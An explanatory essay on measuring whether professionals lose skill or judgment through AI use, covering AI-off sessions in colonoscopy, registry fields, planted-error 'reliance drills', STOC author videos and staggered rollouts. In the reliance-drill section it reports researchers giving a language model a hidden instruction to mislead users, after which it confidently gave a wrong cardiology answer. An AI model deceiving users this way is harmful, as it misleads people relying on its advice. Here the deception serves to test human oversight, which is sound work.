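Some medical societies have suggested that doctors sometimes work without AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, recommends tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced, and 92% of those who voted agreed. It adds that a period without AI might be necessary to see how the software has affected doctors' own ability, and that hospitals could consider withdrawing AI if they find harm. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a British position statement on heart ultrasound by Bennett, Wild and colleagues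 (2026), lists deskilling as a concern but proposes education and quality assurance rather than tests without AI.

Practice sessions without AI produce a statistic only if someone records the results, and how the sessions are chosen also matters. In the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, patients examined with AI differed from those examined without it, even though the center had divided patients equally between its rooms. Software could choose the sessions at random so that neither doctors nor schedulers could steer easier patients toward or away from AI.

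Suppose 20 doctors in one hospital each do 200 colonoscopies a year, and software switches AI off for a tenth of the procedures. The hospital would get 400 unaided results a year. Detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland takes about 820 unaided results in each period compared, so each period would have to last about two years. Ten such hospitals together could detect a fall of about 3 percentage points from one year to the next.

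Collecting this information would put some patients at risk. In the US Veterans Health Administration's study, the detection rate rose by about 4 percentage points at facilities with AI. If AI made the same difference here, doctors would miss adenomas in about 17 more patients a year across the 400 unaided colonoscopies. Most adenomas never become cancer, but a hospital would still need a good reason to accept those misses. One reason is that doctors sometimes have to work without the software, and an unmeasured loss of skill could then harm patients. For scans, recording the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's would avoid the added risk.

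In office work, the main drawback of having people work without AI is the extra time it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that requiring this limits AI's benefits and goes against people's incentives. But if AI raises a lawyer's output by 20%, working without it one day in 20 lowers total output by less than 1%.

Sessions without AI are also practice, so they may prevent some of the loss they are supposed to measure. Hospitals could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to work unaided in one session out of 20 and others in one out of five. If only the first group's skills declined, hospitals would have a better idea of how much practice is enough, which aviation regulators still don't know. Isolated sessions would not show whether a loss lasts, so hospitals would also need to withdraw AI from doctors for several weeks and see whether their skills recovered.

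### Recording whether AI was on

Medical registries could add a field to record whether AI was on during each procedure. The AI software could fill in this field and its own version number automatically, so doctors would have no extra paperwork. The main cost would be connecting equipment from different manufacturers to the registry.

Silva (2025), in *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, reports that the World Endoscopy Organization has recommended a central registry of AI models, their updates and the evidence that they work. The registry would help researchers tell whether a detection rate rose because the software improved. But it would not show whether a doctor had AI on during a particular procedure, so it could not replace the extra field.

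The field would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. Suppose again that doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from 50.7% to 44.7%, that their rate with AI is 57.4%, and that AI was in fact on in 10% of the procedures marked "off." The recorded unaided rate would be:

**0.9 × 44.7% + 0.1 × 57.4% = 46.0%**

The registry would show a fall of 4.7 points instead of 6, which understates the decline but would still be easy to detect in a large registry.

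A registry that identified doctors and recorded whether the AI software was on or off could separate frequent users from occasional ones, but it would be a poor measure of how much each doctor relied on the software. One doctor might search the bowel carefully and treat AI as a second opinion, while another might wait for it to mark something.

A yes-or-no field would be less useful in law, auditing and software, where AI may write one paragraph or function and a person the next. Employers could log what their own AI tools contribute to each document, but would miss anything staff pasted in from a personal chatbot.

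### Planting errors in AI's output

Measuring judgment requires a different kind of test, in which the AI stays on and is sometimes wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organizations secretly put mistakes into an AI's advice and see whether employees report them. The paper compares these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

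It is easy to make an AI give wrong answers deliberately. Hunter and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini a hidden instruction to mislead the user, then asked it which disorder causes a certain heart sound. It answered that the cause was a narrowed valve and gave a convincing explanation, but the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

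Employees might miss more planted errors because they had lost the skill to recognize them or because they had stopped looking. To distinguish these, examiners would also need to give people similar cases without AI. The following figures are invented:

| Share of cases people get right | First test | Later, if people check less | Later, if people lose skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 80% | 65% |
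| With wrong advice from AI | 60% | 45% | 45% |

Results with wrong advice fall by the same amount in both cases, and only the results without AI show which explanation is right.

A drill also needs to be realistic, and employees would soon be on their guard if every fifth document contained a planted error. If only one in 100 did, an organization would need about 38,000 documents in each period to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors that people notice. The form for reporting errors should also stay the same, because a more awkward form could reduce corrections and look like a decline in judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort.

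A drill that deliberately gives a doctor false advice could harm a patient. Hunter and colleagues would let managers avoid running drills during emergencies and let some doctors suspend them. They would never run one in a live nuclear command system. For riskier work, they recommend a separate training environment where nobody gets hurt, although people may behave less naturally there. In lower-risk work, such as checking AI-drafted emails to patients, a hospital could hold back any message with a planted error until someone had corrected it.

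Drills could also make employees anxious, too suspicious of good advice or more inclined to use chatbots that their employer can't monitor. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining each drill afterward and starting with a simple warning for people who fail. An employer that only wants to measure its whole workforce wouldn't need to identify or warn individuals, which should make the drills less unpopular.

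### Asking people to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to check whether authors understand papers that AI may have helped them produce. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 meeting, authors must therefore submit a video explaining each paper, and nobody may submit more than five papers.

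STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. At least one author must appear on screen and give the talk, although AI may help with the slides. The organizers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

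The burden is considerable, since STOC lists 1,665 submissions and watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 program committee members. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) reports spending half a week on a polished video for the 2026 meeting. A simple recording should take much less time, and the 2027 rules don't require polish.

An author could still ask AI for a script and rehearse it, since nobody asks questions during the recording. Only one author has to appear, so reviewers learn nothing about the others from the video. A live conversation would be harder to fake but would take far more of the reviewers' time. The organizers call the new policies experiments and plan to keep what works.

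Reviewers use the videos to judge individual papers and may not watch them all, so the videos don't amount to a statistic. But if two reviewers scored a random sample of 200 videos every year on the same scale, the average would show whether authors' understanding was changing. It would measure how well authors understand finished proofs, so it could stay the same even if they lost the ability to find proofs.

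### Testing people before AI arrives

Workplaces that have not yet adopted AI can still provide a baseline, but only if someone tests their staff before AI is introduced. Suppose a company plans to install AI in 20 hospitals. It could equip five of them every six months, in random order, and measure unaided skill at all 20 throughout. Every hospital would then have results from before and after installation, and those still waiting would show how skill was changing for other reasons.

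The random order matters because early and late adopters usually differ. According to Silva, the World Endoscopy Organization's panel expects AI to reach well-resourced centers first, so a simple comparison would partly measure the effect of money. The last five hospitals would get AI 18 months after the first, which could harm some of their patients. But few companies can install new equipment everywhere at once, and choosing the order at random need not slow installation.

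Trainees have no earlier scores of their own, so they need a separate baseline. Ong and colleagues recommend tracking trainees' reasoning and practical skills over time, especially in specialties where AI is becoming routine, and perhaps restricting AI until trainees have mastered the basics. Examiners could test every group of trainees at the same stage, without AI, and compare each group with earlier ones. In a small specialty with 100 trainees a year, detecting a loss of 0.2 SD would take about four years of results from before AI and four from after.

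Most people who begin professional training now have already used chatbots for years. They can still provide a baseline for a specialized tool they have never used, such as colonoscopy software, but not for general skills like writing. For general skills, exam boards would have to use material from before late 2022. A board that has kept unpublished questions and candidates' answers from that time could give today's trainees the same questions and compare the answers, provided the syllabus hasn't changed.
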